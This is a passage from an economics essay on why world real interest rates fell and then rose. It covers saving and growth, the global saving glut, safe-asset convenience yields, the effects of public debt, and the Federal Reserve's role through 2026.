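Barriers to international lending could make these flows smaller, but should not direct them toward slower-growing countries. Foreign aid does not explain the pattern either. Because the model assumes people foresee two decades of growth perfectly, it has the richest group of developing countries borrowing more than eight times their 1980 output. Its exact predictions are therefore not credible, but it is harder to dismiss the fact that capital flows in the opposite direction from the one it predicts.

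The published version, *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2013), traces the puzzle to national saving. Investment tends to be higher in countries where productivity grows faster, as theory predicts, but saving is higher by even more.

Faster growth in one economy can raise or lower the world real rate, depending on how much its saving rises. Suppose an economy that produces 10% of world output starts to grow faster, and its investment rises by 5% of its GDP. If its saving does not change, it has to borrow an extra 0.5% of world output. Under Rachel and Smith's conversion, in which extra saving of 4% of GDP lowers the real rate by 90 basis points, the world rate rises by about 11 basis points. If its saving rises by 10% of its GDP instead, it lends an extra 0.5% of world output and the rate falls by about 11 basis points. This may be one reason real rates fell after 1980 even though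 catch-up in poorer countries added a full percentage point to world growth.

### Growth first, saving later

Countries that save more also tend to grow faster, and Carroll and Weil (1993), in *Saving and Growth*, found that the growth usually came first. Economists had long assumed that saving caused the growth, because it pays for investment. South Korea's income grew by 6.1% a year between 1960 and 1974, when the country saved 10.4% of its income. Between 1975 and 1987, growth was slightly slower, at 5.3% a year, but the saving rate was 27.8%. In Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong, fast growth also came before high saving.

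They also tested whether growth comes before higher saving or after it, using five-year averages from 1958 to 1987 for up to 64 countries. Past growth helped predict saving even after they controlled for past saving, but high saving did not predict faster growth. In the 22 OECD countries, the link from past growth to saving loses statistical significance once the test controls for changes common to all of them. Excluding Japan, Hong Kong and South Korea also lowers the slope of the simple relation between saving and growth from 1.06 to 0.62 (standard error 0.69).

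The standard growth model does not produce this sequence. When Carroll and Weil raised productivity growth in the model from 2% to 3% a year, the saving rate fell at once. With σ = 1 it stayed below its old level for eight years, and with σ = 0.25 it never recovered. The model can produce high saving in a fast-growing country that starts with little capital, but only because interest rates are extremely high, above 50% a year in some simulations. Savers in many fast-growing countries actually earned low rates.

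Carroll and Weil found a similar pattern among households. Among 287 American households headed by people aged 30 to 40, an extra percentage point of predictable income growth was associated with additional wealth of almost 5% of a year's income. Two other surveys gave similar results. But Carroll and Weil predicted income growth from education and occupation. Patient people may stay in education longer and choose careers in which pay rises steadily, and they would also save more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people will save more if they learn that their income will grow faster.

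### Why would people who are getting richer save more?

Economies with fast productivity growth may save more because their young workers earn much more than the old ever did. In Franco Modigliani's life-cycle theory, young workers save and old people spend, so this gap in earnings makes the saving of the young outweigh the spending of the old. This works only if each worker's own pay does not also rise faster.

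Habits may also help explain why fast-growing economies save so much. Overland, Carroll and Weil (2000), in *Saving and Growth with Habit Formation*, assume that people's satisfaction depends partly on how their consumption compares with what they are used to. People who grew up poor are slow to raise their spending when their income rises quickly, and they save the difference. If habits are strong enough, faster growth can raise saving.

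Habits also weaken the long-run link between growth and the real rate. Suppose satisfaction depends on consumption divided by the habitual level raised to a power γ, where γ is zero if habits do not matter. On a steady growth path, the Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + [(1 − γ)/σ + γ] × g

With σ = 0.25, an extra percentage point of growth raises the real rate by 4 points if there are no habits and by 1.75 points if γ is 0.75. Habits can explain a long period in which growth and saving rise together, but permanently faster growth still raises the real rate.

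Habits may not explain much of why faster-growing countries save more. *Saving and Growth: Evidence from Micro Data* examines households in four countries and concludes that habits imply only very small effects of growth on saving. People also do too little life-cycle saving for Modigliani's mechanism to have a large effect. So most of the relation between growth and saving across countries must have another cause.

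Tight credit is a plausible reason for high saving in fast-growing economies. A young couple who expect much higher incomes may want to borrow for a home, but if banks don't lend to households, the couple have to save first. Schroth (2016), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, bases an explanation of the puzzle on scarce consumer credit, and points out that foreign direct investment does go to fast-growing countries. Local households, however, save even more than the new investment requires.

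Business owners may also save to protect themselves against risk. *A Reappraisal of the Allocation Puzzle through the Portfolio Approach* (Benhima, 2013) models investors who cannot insure against the failure of their own projects. When productivity rises, they invest more and take on more risk, so they also want to hold more safe bonds. If their own country does not issue enough, they buy foreign ones. Growth then raises demand for safe assets in particular, as well as saving in general.

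China shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Urban households there saved 17% of their disposable income in 1995 and 24% in 2005. They had reason to save because public pensions were weak and they had to pay a growing share of housing, education and health costs themselves. But the national saving rate, which includes saving by companies and the government, fell through the late 1990s before rising rapidly in the 2000s, as Bonham and Wiemer (2012) note in *Chinese Saving Dynamics*. A poor safety net can explain a high saving rate more easily than this fall and rise. Bonham and Wiemer think precautionary saving does not readily explain the changes, and examine GDP growth and the share of dependants in the population instead.

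### The global saving glut

In 2005 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, linked these savings to low interest rates in the United States. In *The Global Saving Glut and the U.S. Current Account Deficit* (Bernanke, 2005), he argued that much of the cause of the country's heavy borrowing from abroad lay overseas. Most commentators at the time blamed Americans for saving too little.

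A country's current account balance equals its saving minus its investment, so a country with a deficit borrows from the rest of the world. The table uses Bernanke's figures, in billions of dollars.

| Current account balance | 1996 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −120 | −413 | −666 |
| Other industrial countries | 162 | 82 | 266 |
| Developing countries | −90 | 131 | 326 |
| – Asia | −41 | 87 | 180 |
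| – Latin America | −39 | −48 | 9 |
| – Middle East and Africa | 1 | 75 | 116 |
| – Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | −14 | 17 | 12 |

Between 1996 and 2004, the American deficit grew by $546 billion, and developing countries went from borrowing $90 billion a year to lending $326 billion. Bernanke traced this shift mainly to the financial crises that hit Mexico in 1994, East Asia in 1997–98, and then Russia, Brazil and Argentina. Governments that had seen foreign lenders flee began building reserves of foreign currency. They sold bonds to their own citizens and used the money to buy US Treasuries and other foreign assets, which also kept their currencies cheap and helped exporters. In their published paper, Gourinchas and Jeanne also find a connection between the allocation puzzle and reserves.

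China accounted for a small part of the change at this stage. Its surplus rose by $48 billion, less than half as much as that of the Middle East and Africa, where oil revenues had surged. Consumption smoothing can explain why oil exporters saved, since a country that expects high oil prices to be temporary should save most of the windfall.

The best evidence for Bernanke's argument is that American borrowing rose while real rates fell. If Americans had only wanted to borrow more, they would have had to offer lenders a higher rate. Instead, the yield on ten-year inflation-linked Treasuries fell from 4.3% in March 2000 to about 1.8% in April 2005, and comparable yields in Britain, France and Japan were between 0.4% and 1.8%. The federal budget cannot explain the early part of the rise in borrowing either, because the current account deficit grew by about $300 billion between 1996 and 2000,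 when the budget was in surplus.

The timing fits less well. More than half of the change in developing countries' balances, $222 billion out of $417 billion, had happened by 2000, when the real yield was still high. Bernanke argues that foreign savings went into American shares during the technology boom and lowered real rates only after share prices crashed and firms cut investment. That is reasonable, but it means that yields fell after 2000 partly because demand for investment fell.

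The $417 billion was also modest relative to the world economy, at about 3.6% of American GDP or roughly 1% of world output. Under Rachel and Smith's conversion, that amount would have lowered the real rate by a little over 20 basis points, whereas the rate actually fell by 250. This comparison understates the glut, because current accounts record what countries lent after interest rates had adjusted, not what they wanted to lend at the old rates. Still, extra saving would have to be several times larger than recorded lending to explain most of the decline.

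Some critics argue that gross capital flows matter more than net flows. In 2004 Americans invested $818 billion abroad, so foreigners supplied more than $1.4 trillion, over twice the current account deficit. When European banks borrowed dollars from American money-market funds to buy American mortgage bonds, they left the current account unchanged but made mortgages cheaper and the financial system more fragile.

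The objection explains the credit boom before 2008 well, but it explains low safe rates less well, because money that leaves a country and comes back does not add to the world's saving. The European bank in the example also supplied investors with more apparently safe deposits and took risky bonds off the market, which should narrow the gap between risky and safe yields rather than lower safe yields. Gross flows show that the kind of assets foreigners buy matters, as well as how much they save.

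### The shortage of safe assets

A general glut of saving should lower the return on every kind of asset. Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas developed a narrower explanation, that the world lacks assets investors trust to keep their value in a crisis. As emerging economies became richer, their demand for these assets rose, but they lacked the institutions to create them. American banks met some of the demand before 2008 by turning mortgages into bonds with high credit ratings. When these bonds proved unsafe, the supply of safe assets shrank just as frightened investors wanted more of them.

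The return that investors give up for safety and easy sale is the convenience yield:

safe real rate = m − convenience yield

Here m is the return investors would require if government bonds had no such advantages, and the Ramsey rule is a theory of m. If m is 3% and the convenience yield rises from 0.7% to 1.7%, the safe rate falls from 2.3% to 1.3%, even though expected growth has not changed.

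*The Aggregate Demand for Treasury Debt* (Krishnamurthy and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2012) estimated that safety and liquidity lowered Treasury yields by an average of 73 basis points between 1926 and 2008. It compared the yields of Treasuries with those of bonds that are about as safe but harder to sell, and the yields of bonds that are equally easy to sell but differ in safety. These gaps narrow when the government issues more debt. This supports the paper's interpretation, because investors should pay less for safety and liquidity when Treasuries are plentiful, whereas there is no obvious reason for corporate default risk to depend on the supply of Treasuries.

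Del Negro, Giannone and colleagues (2017), in *Safety, Liquidity, and the Natural Rate of Interest*, studied how much of the recent fall in American rates came from a higher convenience yield. They estimated that the trend in the short-term real rate fell from 2.4% to 1.1% between early 1998 and the end of 2016. Over the same period, the yield gap widened between Treasuries and corporate bonds rated Baa, the lowest investment grade. They attributed the trend in this gap to convenience, which accounts for 0.93 percentage points of the fall (95% interval 0.49 to 1.35). The remaining 0.35 points or so come from a decline in m, and even the 68% interval for that decline almost includes zero. In versions of the model that use data on consumption or productivity, slower growth accounts for up to 0.6 points, but these estimates are also very imprecise.

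*Global Trends in Interest Rates* (Del Negro, Giannone and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to seven rich countries since 1870. The table breaks down the fall in the world real rate in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Cause | 1980–2016 | 1990–2016 | 1997–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher convenience yield | −0.71 (−1.51 to 0.11) | −0.92 (−1.67 to −0.19) | −0.65 (−1.25 to −0.02) |
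| Slower growth in consumption per person | −0.74 (−1.50 to −0.03) | −0.61 (−1.28 to 0.06) | −0.35 (−0.88 to 0.19) |
| Everything else | −0.47 (−1.21 to 0.31) | −0.42 (−1.07 to 0.25) | −0.24 (−0.78 to 0.30) |
| **Total** | **−1.93** | **−1.94** | **−1.22** |

Slower growth and a higher convenience yield on safe assets each account for a little under 40% of the fall since 1980, but since 1997 growth has contributed only about half as much as the convenience yield. The estimated total fall is much smaller than Rachel and Smith's 450 basis points because trends in the model change slowly by assumption, and much of the fall in actual rates counts as temporary.

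The estimated effect of growth, 0.74 percentage points, is within the range of 0.5 to 1 point from the accounting exercises and surveys. But about half of it comes before 1997, while Rachel and Smith put almost all of growth's effect after 2008. This is partly because Del Negro and colleagues measure growth by consumption per person in seven rich countries, where it had been slowing since about 1980, and leave out China and the other economies whose growth kept the world average up.

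The gap between corporate and government bond yields also includes compensation for default risk, and the estimates for convenience depend on the strong assumption that this compensation has no long-run trend. Average default rates had no clear trend, and allowing for changes in them made the results stronger. But investors may have become more afraid of rare, severe recessions in which many companies default together. That would widen the gap even if Treasuries had become no more convenient. The evidence is even weaker for the world as a whole, since the model uses corporate yields only from the United States.

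### The return on capital hardly fell

Several studies found that the return on business capital stayed roughly level while safe rates fell. They include work by Emmanuel Farhi and François Gourio; Magali Marx, Benoît Mojon and François Velde; and Ricardo Reis. According to Del Negro and colleagues' 2018 paper, Òscar Jordà and co-authors found the same for shares and housing in 16 countries since the mid-1980s.

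Miller, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Sovereign default and the decline in interest rates*, point out that a greater desire to save should have made shares much more expensive and started an investment boom. American investment instead fell from an average of 7.7% of the capital stock to 6.8% in 2024, which is a problem for any explanation based only on extra saving.

Their figures allow an estimate of how far the return on shares fell. In the long run, the expected return equals the dividend yield plus dividend growth. The table assumes that dividends grow as fast as consumption per person.

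| United States, % | 1984–2000 | 2001–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 2.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Consumption growth | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Expected real return on shares | 4.9 | 3.5 | −1.4 |
| Real yield on Treasury bills | 2.9 | −0.5 | −3.4 |
| Gap | 2.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |

The safe rate fell by 3.4 percentage points, but the return on shares fell by only 1.4. A theory of saving, such as the Ramsey rule, might explain the 1.4-point fall common to both, but the further 2-point fall in the safe rate needs another explanation.

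Farhi and Gourio argue that investors came to fear disasters more. When Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise, the yearly chance of a disaster that destroys 15% of consumption had to rise from 2.1% to 4.8% to match the data. They doubt that it rose, because options on American shares, which become more expensive when investors fear a crash, implied about the same volatility in both periods.

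The exercise's conclusion about saving also depends on the value of σ, which economists have not agreed on. With σ = 2, slower growth explains about half a point of the fall in the return on shares, so people must have become more patient to account for the rest. With σ = 0.5, slower growth should have lowered the return by two points, which is more than it fell, so people must have become less patient.

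The return on capital is also hard to measure. Researchers usually divide profits by the value of buildings and equipment. Suppose a company with $100 million of capital earns $10 million, of which $6 million is a normal return on the capital and $4 million is monopoly profit. If the normal return falls to $4 million while the monopoly profit rises to $6 million, the measured return is still 10%, although a new factory would now earn only 4%. Software, brands and know-how cause a similar error if they produce profits but aren't counted as capital. Either error could hide a fall in the return on new investment, so the steady measured return doesn't prove that m stayed the same.

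### Were governments becoming safer?

Miller and colleagues propose that government bonds became less risky. A government can fail to repay in full either by defaulting or by letting inflation reduce the value of its debt. Investors in the 1980s had just lived through high inflation and wanted higher yields to compensate for the risk that it would return. As that fear faded, yields fell, but there was no reason for shares to become much more expensive, because they carry a different risk.

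Subtracting expected inflation from the nominal yield does not remove this effect. If investors expect inflation of 4% but demand an extra percentage point because inflation might reach 10%, the measured real rate is one point too high. British data support the idea. In the 1980s and 1990s, ordinary government bonds earned almost twice as much after inflation as inflation-linked ones, and the difference disappeared after 2000.

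However, yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell a long way, and inflation does not reduce what those bonds pay. The American ten-year real yield fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2000 and 2005 alone. Miller and colleagues can explain this only if investors also became less worried about outright default, at a time when public debt was rising in most rich countries. They reply that debt can rise when investors become more confident in a government's ability to repay. That is possible, but they don't measure that confidence directly, whereas the evidence on inflation risk is fairly direct. Lower inflation risk probably explains part of the fall in nominal yields in the 1980s and 1990s, but much less of the fall in real yields after 2000.

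Del Negro and colleagues interpret the gap between corporate and government bond yields as a measure of the convenience of holding Treasuries, but safer government debt would also widen that gap. Their method cannot distinguish greater convenience from greater safety. In both cases, the measured safe rate falls without any change in expected growth.

### Has the convenience yield shrunk?

Some measures suggest that long-term Treasuries lost their premium over the bonds of other rich countries years ago. Du, Im and Schreger compared yields on five-year bonds. Investors accepted about 21 basis points less on Treasuries than on the other bonds before the financial crisis, and up to 90 basis points less during it. After the crisis, Treasuries yielded on average 8 basis points more than the other bonds, although short-term Treasuries kept their premium.

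A comparison with interest rate swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one, gives a similar result. Treasury yields were below the fixed rate on swaps of the same length before the crisis and have been above it since. The growing supply of Treasuries is a likely reason. Federal debt now exceeds 120% of GDP, and banks and dealers have limited room to hold it.

These findings and those of Del Negro and colleagues, whose convenience yield kept rising until 2016, can both be right because Du and colleagues compare Treasuries with other governments' debt. If German and Japanese bonds became as convenient as American ones, the American advantage would disappear even if investors were paying more for safe government debt everywhere. The comparison with corporate bonds is therefore more relevant to the world real rate, though it also reflects default risk.

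The lost American advantage is also unlikely to be the main cause of the rise in real yields since 2021, because long-term Treasuries had lost it well before real yields reached their record lows. A broader fall in the demand for safe assets could still have contributed. Yields rose on both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries, and Miller and colleagues suggest this is because investors have begun to worry about default again and now fear losses on all government debt. Faster expected growth would also raise both yields, so this pattern is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

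Comparing Treasury yields with yields on sound companies' bonds would help explain a rise in Treasury yields. If Treasuries have become less convenient or less trusted, their yields should rise relative to those on the corporate bonds. If investors expect faster growth, both yields should rise.

### Would expected growth be easier to see in returns on capital?

Demand for safe assets does not directly lower returns on capital, which is an advantage they have over safe rates. But profits depend on how the economy did this year as well as on what people expect, and monopoly profits and unmeasured capital distort the level of returns. The expected return on shares is no better as a test, because the calculation above adds growth to the dividend yield. Slower growth therefore lowers the estimated return whether or not investors' required return has changed.

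Corporate bond yields are probably the best alternative, because they look ahead and companies promise fixed payments. They would also correct for a bias in studies that use government bonds. If the convenience yield changes by δ points for each extra point of expected growth, the slope that researchers find with safe rates is:

measured slope = 1/σ − δ

In the long run δ may be positive, as in Benhima's model, where growth in emerging economies increases the demand for safe bonds. Safe rates would then understate the effect of growth. During a crisis δ is probably negative, because expected growth falls while investors rush into government debt. Both lower safe rates, so the measured slope is too steep. The slope of about one half that Chow and colleagues found could therefore be too low or too high, although their sample leaves out many crises.

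Corporate yields have the opposite bias in a crisis. Suppose σ is 1, expected growth falls by one point, and m falls by one point with it. If the convenience yield rises by half a point, the safe rate falls by 1.5 points. If fear of default adds 0.7 points to corporate yields, they fall by only 0.3 points. The true effect of one point lies between these two estimates. A study that related growth forecasts to both kinds of yield could therefore narrow the range for the effect of growth more than a study of either alone.

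## How far do public debt and central banks move long real rates?

Each extra percentage point of public debt relative to GDP raises long-term interest rates by only about three basis points. Central banks can move long real rates much further within a year or two, but economists disagree about whether central banks can keep those rates high or low for decades. The American ten-year real yield rose by almost four percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, while official forecasts of long-run growth stayed the same.

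### Why government borrowing raises real rates

A government that borrows competes with firms for savings. If savers buy an extra $100 billion of government bonds and do not save more, firms have $100 billion less to spend on buildings and equipment. Capital becomes scarcer, so each remaining unit earns more, and the real rate rises with the return on capital. In the standard growth model the size of the effect is:

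rise in return = α(1 − α) × (GDP / capital)² × (lost capital / GDP)

If capital earns a third of income (α = 1/3) and is worth three times GDP, debt that displaces capital worth 1% of GDP raises the return on capital by 2.5 basis points. *Federal Government Debt and Interest Rates* (Engen and Hubbard, 2004) derives a similar range of two to three basis points. The effect is smaller if foreigners lend part of the money or households save more.

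In the Ramsey model, public debt has no effect on the real rate, which stays at ρ + g/σ. The infinitely lived household knows that its taxes will rise to repay the debt, so it saves the whole of any tax cut. In overlapping-generations models, debt raises the real rate because some of the people who benefit from the borrowing die before taxes rise. Debt can also raise Treasury yields without displacing capital, because investors pay less for safe assets when they are plentiful and may want compensation for the risk of default or inflation.

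### How large is the effect of debt?

Comparing debt with interest rates year by year is misleading because deficits grow in a recession while the central bank cuts rates, so borrowing appears to make rates fall. Laubach (2009), in *New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt*, avoided this problem by comparing the Congressional Budget Office's projections of debt and deficits five years ahead with forward rates, the rates investors can lock in today for loans that begin years from now. A recession should have little effect on either the projections or the forward rates.

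In a 2003 version of the paper, Laubach estimated that each extra percentage point of projected deficit raises long-term rates by roughly 25 basis points. For debt, the estimate was only three to four basis points, according to Apollo's *Studies quantifying the impact on long-term interest rates* (2025). The two estimates are compatible because deficits tend to persist. In *Revisiting the Interest Rate Effects of Federal Debt*, Plante, Richter and Zubairy (2025) calculate that about 75% of a rise in the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) carries over to the next year. An extra point of deficit today eventually adds 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 points of debt. At three basis points per point of debt, rates rise by 12 basis points, close to the 14 they found.

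Other estimates are similar. *The Impact of Debt and Deficits on Long-Term Interest Rates in the US* (Furceri, Goncalves and Li, 2025) added twenty years of data to Laubach's sample and found little change. The Mercatus Center cites a higher figure from William Gale and Peter Orszag, and the Congressional Budget Office relies on a lower one from Neveu and Schafer.

| Estimate | Basis points per point of debt | Basis points per point of deficit |
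|---|---|---|
| Engen and Hubbard | about 3 | |
| Gale and Orszag | 4.9 | |
| Laubach | 3 to 4 | about 25 |
| Neveu and Schafer | 2 | |
| Furceri and colleagues | 2 to 3 | |
| Plante and colleagues | 3 | 14 (primary), 17 (total) |

These studies mostly use data from the same country and overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimates also depend on the method. Debt rose for decades while other influences lowered real rates, so a regression on the levels of the two series can make it look as if debt lowered rates. When Plante and colleagues used levels, their estimates ranged from −3.3 to +1.3 basis points. When they compared changes in projected debt with changes in rates, every version of the regression gave about three basis points.

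In data since 1995, an extra point of debt raised the forward rate by 3.5 basis points. About 2.4 of those came from the term premium and 1.0 from the short-term real rates that investors expect. This measure of the term premium also includes expected inflation and compensation for inflation risk, so the effect on the long real rate could be between 1 and 3.5 basis points.

Even so, large changes in debt can move rates substantially. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects federal debt to rise by 56% of GDP over thirty years, which would add about 170 basis points to long-term rates by this estimate and about 110 by the CBO's. Debt averaged 36% of GDP between 1975 and 2005 and has since reached 100%, enough to raise long-term nominal rates by about 190 basis points. Rates fell for much of that time anyway, so other influences must have lowered them by more than the net decline.

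Plante and colleagues also tested whether rates respond to the Congressional Budget Office's growth projections, and found no sign that they do. In their main estimate, an extra percentage point of expected growth lowers the forward rate by 14 basis points, with a standard error of 22. The 95% interval runs from −57 to +30, which excludes the 50 basis points that Chow and colleagues found in survey data. The estimates range from −18 to +12 basis points across nine versions.

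This is evidence against a strong link, but it is not decisive, because the office revises its growth projections by small amounts and investors may not share them. If half the variance in the revisions were unrelated to what investors expect, a true effect of 50 basis points would be estimated as 25, which is inside the interval.

### Did long rates fall because of the Federal Reserve?

Daily bond prices, like the long historical series of Borio and colleagues, raise the possibility that central banks influence real rates for decades. *The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates* (Hillenbrand, 2025) found that the whole fall in US Treasury yields since 1989 took place in three-day windows around Federal Reserve meetings. The Fed schedules eight meetings a year, so these windows cover only about a tenth of trading days. Yield changes on other days cancelled out over time.

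Hillenbrand found that the pattern also holds for real yields on inflation-linked bonds. Long-term yields fell when the Federal Reserve cut its short rate and when its policymakers lowered their published forecast of where that rate would settle in the long run.

Yields in other countries also fell mainly around Federal Reserve meetings. Across advanced economies, almost 70% of the fall in long-term rates between the early 1990s and 2023 came in the three days around each meeting, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Monetary policy and the secular decline in long-term interest rates*. Meetings of other central banks had little lasting effect, even on their own countries' yields.

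Chance could partly explain why the total change outside the windows is near zero. Ten-year yields typically move by about six basis points a day, so random moves over some 7,000 days would usually add up to about five percentage points in one direction or the other. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall inside the windows, where the five-year rate starting in five years fell by an average of 0.73 basis points a day over roughly 840 days, or about six percentage points in all. A drift that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

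Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, confirmed the pattern for 1989 to 2024 in *A surprising pattern is hidden behind the trend in long-term interest rates*, but found that some meetings contributed more than others. It points out that trading increases when investors have to replace expiring futures contracts. If much of the fall in rates happened on those dates, the trading calendar may be part of the explanation, alongside the news at the meetings.

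### Does the central bank set r* or reveal it?

The timing of the fall does not show that the Federal Reserve caused it. Suppose ageing slowly lowers r*, which nobody can observe. Investors know that Federal Reserve economists study r* full time, so when policymakers lower their long-run forecast, investors lower theirs too. Yields then fall on the day of the meeting, even though ageing is the cause. Hillenbrand similarly interprets the announcements as guiding investors about the long-run path of rates. Slower growth could be part of what investors learn, since policymakers gave it as a reason for lowering their forecasts in 2014.

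Inflation data suggest that the Federal Reserve mostly lowered real rates as r* fell, rather than holding them below r*. Holding the real rate below r* for decades should have overheated the economy and raised inflation. In the Holston-Laubach-Williams model, where inflation builds on past inflation, keeping the rate one percentage point below r* would leave inflation 1 to 3.5 percentage points higher after ten years. American inflation instead stayed close to 2%, and often below it, from the mid-1990s until the pandemic.

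The test is weaker if people trust the central bank's inflation target, because their expectations then stay near 2% even when the economy overheats. Inflation therefore does not build on itself, and a real rate that is slightly too low could go unnoticed for a long time. A policy error of half a percentage point is possible, but one large enough to explain most of the 450-basis-point fall in world real rates is not plausible.

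### Policy regimes

Bianchi, Lettau and Ludvigson (2022), in *Monetary Policy and Asset Valuation*, attribute much more to the central bank. They estimate that changes in how the Federal Reserve sets rates account for two thirds of the fall in its real policy rate since the early 1980s. They divide the years from 1961 to 2017 into "hawkish" periods, when the Fed fought inflation hard (late 1978 to autumn 2001 and mid-2006 to mid-2008), and "dovish" periods, when it tolerated inflation more.

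Policy has such lasting effects in their model because people base their inflation expectations mostly on the inflation they have experienced. Suppose people expect 8% inflation and the central bank wants 3%. It raises its nominal rate to 12%, which makes the real rate 4%. People lower their expectations only slowly, so the bank has to keep the real rate high for years. After a switch to a policy that tolerates more inflation, the real rate stays low for years for the same reason.

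The real policy rate fell from 10.22% in 1981 to 0.56% in 2017. When the model includes only the changes in policy, the rate falls from 6.55% to 0.20%, which is 6.35 points of the total 9.67-point decline. But the comparison starts at the peak of the fight against inflation, a period Rachel and Smith excluded from their 450-basis-point figure for that reason. The policy rate is also an overnight rate, which moves much more than a ten-year bond yield.

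The result depends entirely on expectations adjusting slowly. If people in the model believe the central bank's target at once, changes in policy have no effect on the real rate. The model also fits the years after 2001 only if the Federal Reserve was aiming for inflation of 2.9% a quarter, or nearly 12% a year, when it wanted about 2% a year. Bianchi and colleagues interpret this number as a stand-in for bond purchases and promises of low rates, which the model leaves out. A lower r* for other reasons could also have kept rates down without raising inflation.

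In an earlier version of the paper, Lettau, Ludvigson and Bianchi reported that the periods of low rates and high asset prices coincided with lower expected growth and more uncertainty. The Ramsey rule predicts low real rates under those conditions, so growth and policy may each have contributed. The paper provides convincing evidence that policy explains the early-1980s peak and some of the decline that followed, but its evidence about long real rates in the 2010s is much weaker.

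### The rise since 2021

The last five years are a good test of what moves real rates because the changes were large. The table combines daily and monthly figures from Commodities Chart's *US 10-Year Treasury Real Interest Rates* and its thirty-year bond page, FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, and Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026).

| Date | Ten-year real yield | Thirty-year real yield |
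|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 (lowest days) | −1.21% | −0.59% |
| March 2022 (lowest days) | below −1% | |
| End of 2022 | about 1.6% | |
| October 2023 | 2.49% | |
| December 2025 | 1.85% | |
| 3 April 2026 | 1.97% | 2.67% |
| June 2026 (average) | 2.18% | |
| October 2026 (average) | 2.78% | |
| 4 December 2026 | 2.90% | |

The nominal thirty-year Treasury yielded 5.27% on 21 August 2026, according to FRED. If investors expected inflation of about 2.25%, the real yield was about 3%. Real yields are now higher than at almost any time since the panic of late 2008, though well below the 4.4% of January 2000.

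Forecasts of long-run growth did not follow this path. The median Federal Reserve policymaker expected long-run growth of 1.8% in December 2021 and gave the same figure each December through 2024. Meanwhile, the ten-year real yield rose by 3.7 percentage points and then partly fell back. Investors may have expected different growth than policymakers did, but their expectations would have had to rise by several points to explain the increase in yields, and no mainstream forecast rose by nearly that much.

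The next table shows how much each influence alone would have had to change to explain two episodes. It uses Plante and colleagues' estimates for debt and deficits and a slope of 0.5 to 1 for growth. For policy, it assumes that investors expect the short-term real rate to be higher for five years and then return to its old path.

| Influence | March–December 2022 (+2.6 points) | December 2025–December 2026 (+1.05 points) |
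|---|---|---|
| Projected debt | 87% of GDP higher | 35% of GDP higher |
| Projected primary deficit | 19% of GDP higher | 7.5% of GDP higher |
| Short-term real rate for five years | 5.2 points higher | 2.1 points higher |
| Expected growth | 2.6 to 5.2 points higher | 1.1 to 2.1 points higher |

Monetary policy was probably the main cause of the rise in long real rates in 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its nominal rate from about zero to more than 4% that year, after inflation had reached a forty-year high, and investors who had expected several years of negative real rates had to change their forecasts. Debt could have been the main cause only if investors had suddenly become far more sensitive to it.

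Yet a temporary tightening should barely affect the thirty-year yield. A real rate that is three points higher for two years adds 0.6 points to the ten-year yield but only 0.2 to the thirty-year yield. The thirty-year real yield rose by 3.3 points between late 2021 and April 2026. Combined with the ten-year yields, this implies that the real rate expected between ten and thirty years ahead, including any term premium, rose from roughly −0.3% to 3%. Investors either came to expect a much higher r* or wanted a much larger term premium.

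Laubach-Williams estimates of r* rose by no more than half a percentage point between 2019 and 2024, which suggests that the rise in long real rates came more from the term premium than from r*. But the estimates adjust slowly to new data, so they could have missed part of a recent increase in r*.

Reductions in central banks' bond holdings may have raised the term premium. The Federal Reserve began to shrink its holdings in mid-2022, mostly by not replacing bonds that matured, and by late 2025 its Treasury holdings had fallen by about 9% of GDP. Plante and colleagues' main estimate is that each reduction of 1% of GDP raises the forward rate by 4.7 basis points, so the full decline would add about 40 basis points. The standard error is as large as the estimate, so the total effect could be zero or more than a percentage point. Econbrowser's *A skeptical view of the impact of the Fed's balance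 sheet* notes that some of the strongest evidence for large effects comes from a few key announcement dates, and results that depend on so few chosen days are fragile.

Demand from foreign governments is more clearly related to yields. When their bond holdings fall by 1% of GDP, the forward rate is 27 basis points higher, with a standard error of 10. Some of this may be reverse causation, because a rise in yields lowers the market value of the bonds these governments hold.

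### Why did yields rise again in 2026?

The ten-year real yield was 1.843% at a Treasury auction in November 2025, according to Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). A year later it was about a percentage point higher. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed that most of the rise in nominal yields since late February, just before the war between the United States and Iran began, was in real yields. The inflation rate implied by bond prices fell slightly over the year to December, so higher expected inflation was not the reason for the year's increase.

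*Bond Yields* (Chinn, 2026) suggests that a large tax cut and an open-ended war partly explain the rise in long rates. Fiscal policy probably contributed, but by the usual estimates a primary deficit two points larger would add only about 30 basis points. The composition of the rise also does not fit a mainly fiscal explanation well, because debt mostly raises the term premium.

In *Lawler: Update on MBS Yields and Spreads* (McBride, 2026), the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models that split the ten-year yield into expected short rates and a term premium. The yield rose between the end of 2025 and mid-October 2026. In two of the models, almost all of the rise came from expected short rates, while in the third, slightly less than half came from the term premium. Lawler infers that investors now expect a higher neutral rate, and notes that the rise began at about the same time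 as a surge in borrowing for AI.

However, the split between the term premium and expected short rates is sensitive to the dates chosen. The New York Fed's model was one of the two that found almost no role for the term premium. Over the year to late November, according to Vizer, the same model attributed 0.36 points of the rise to the term premium and about 0.54 points to expected short rates. Moving the start and end dates by a few weeks raised the term premium's share of the rise from almost nothing to 40%.

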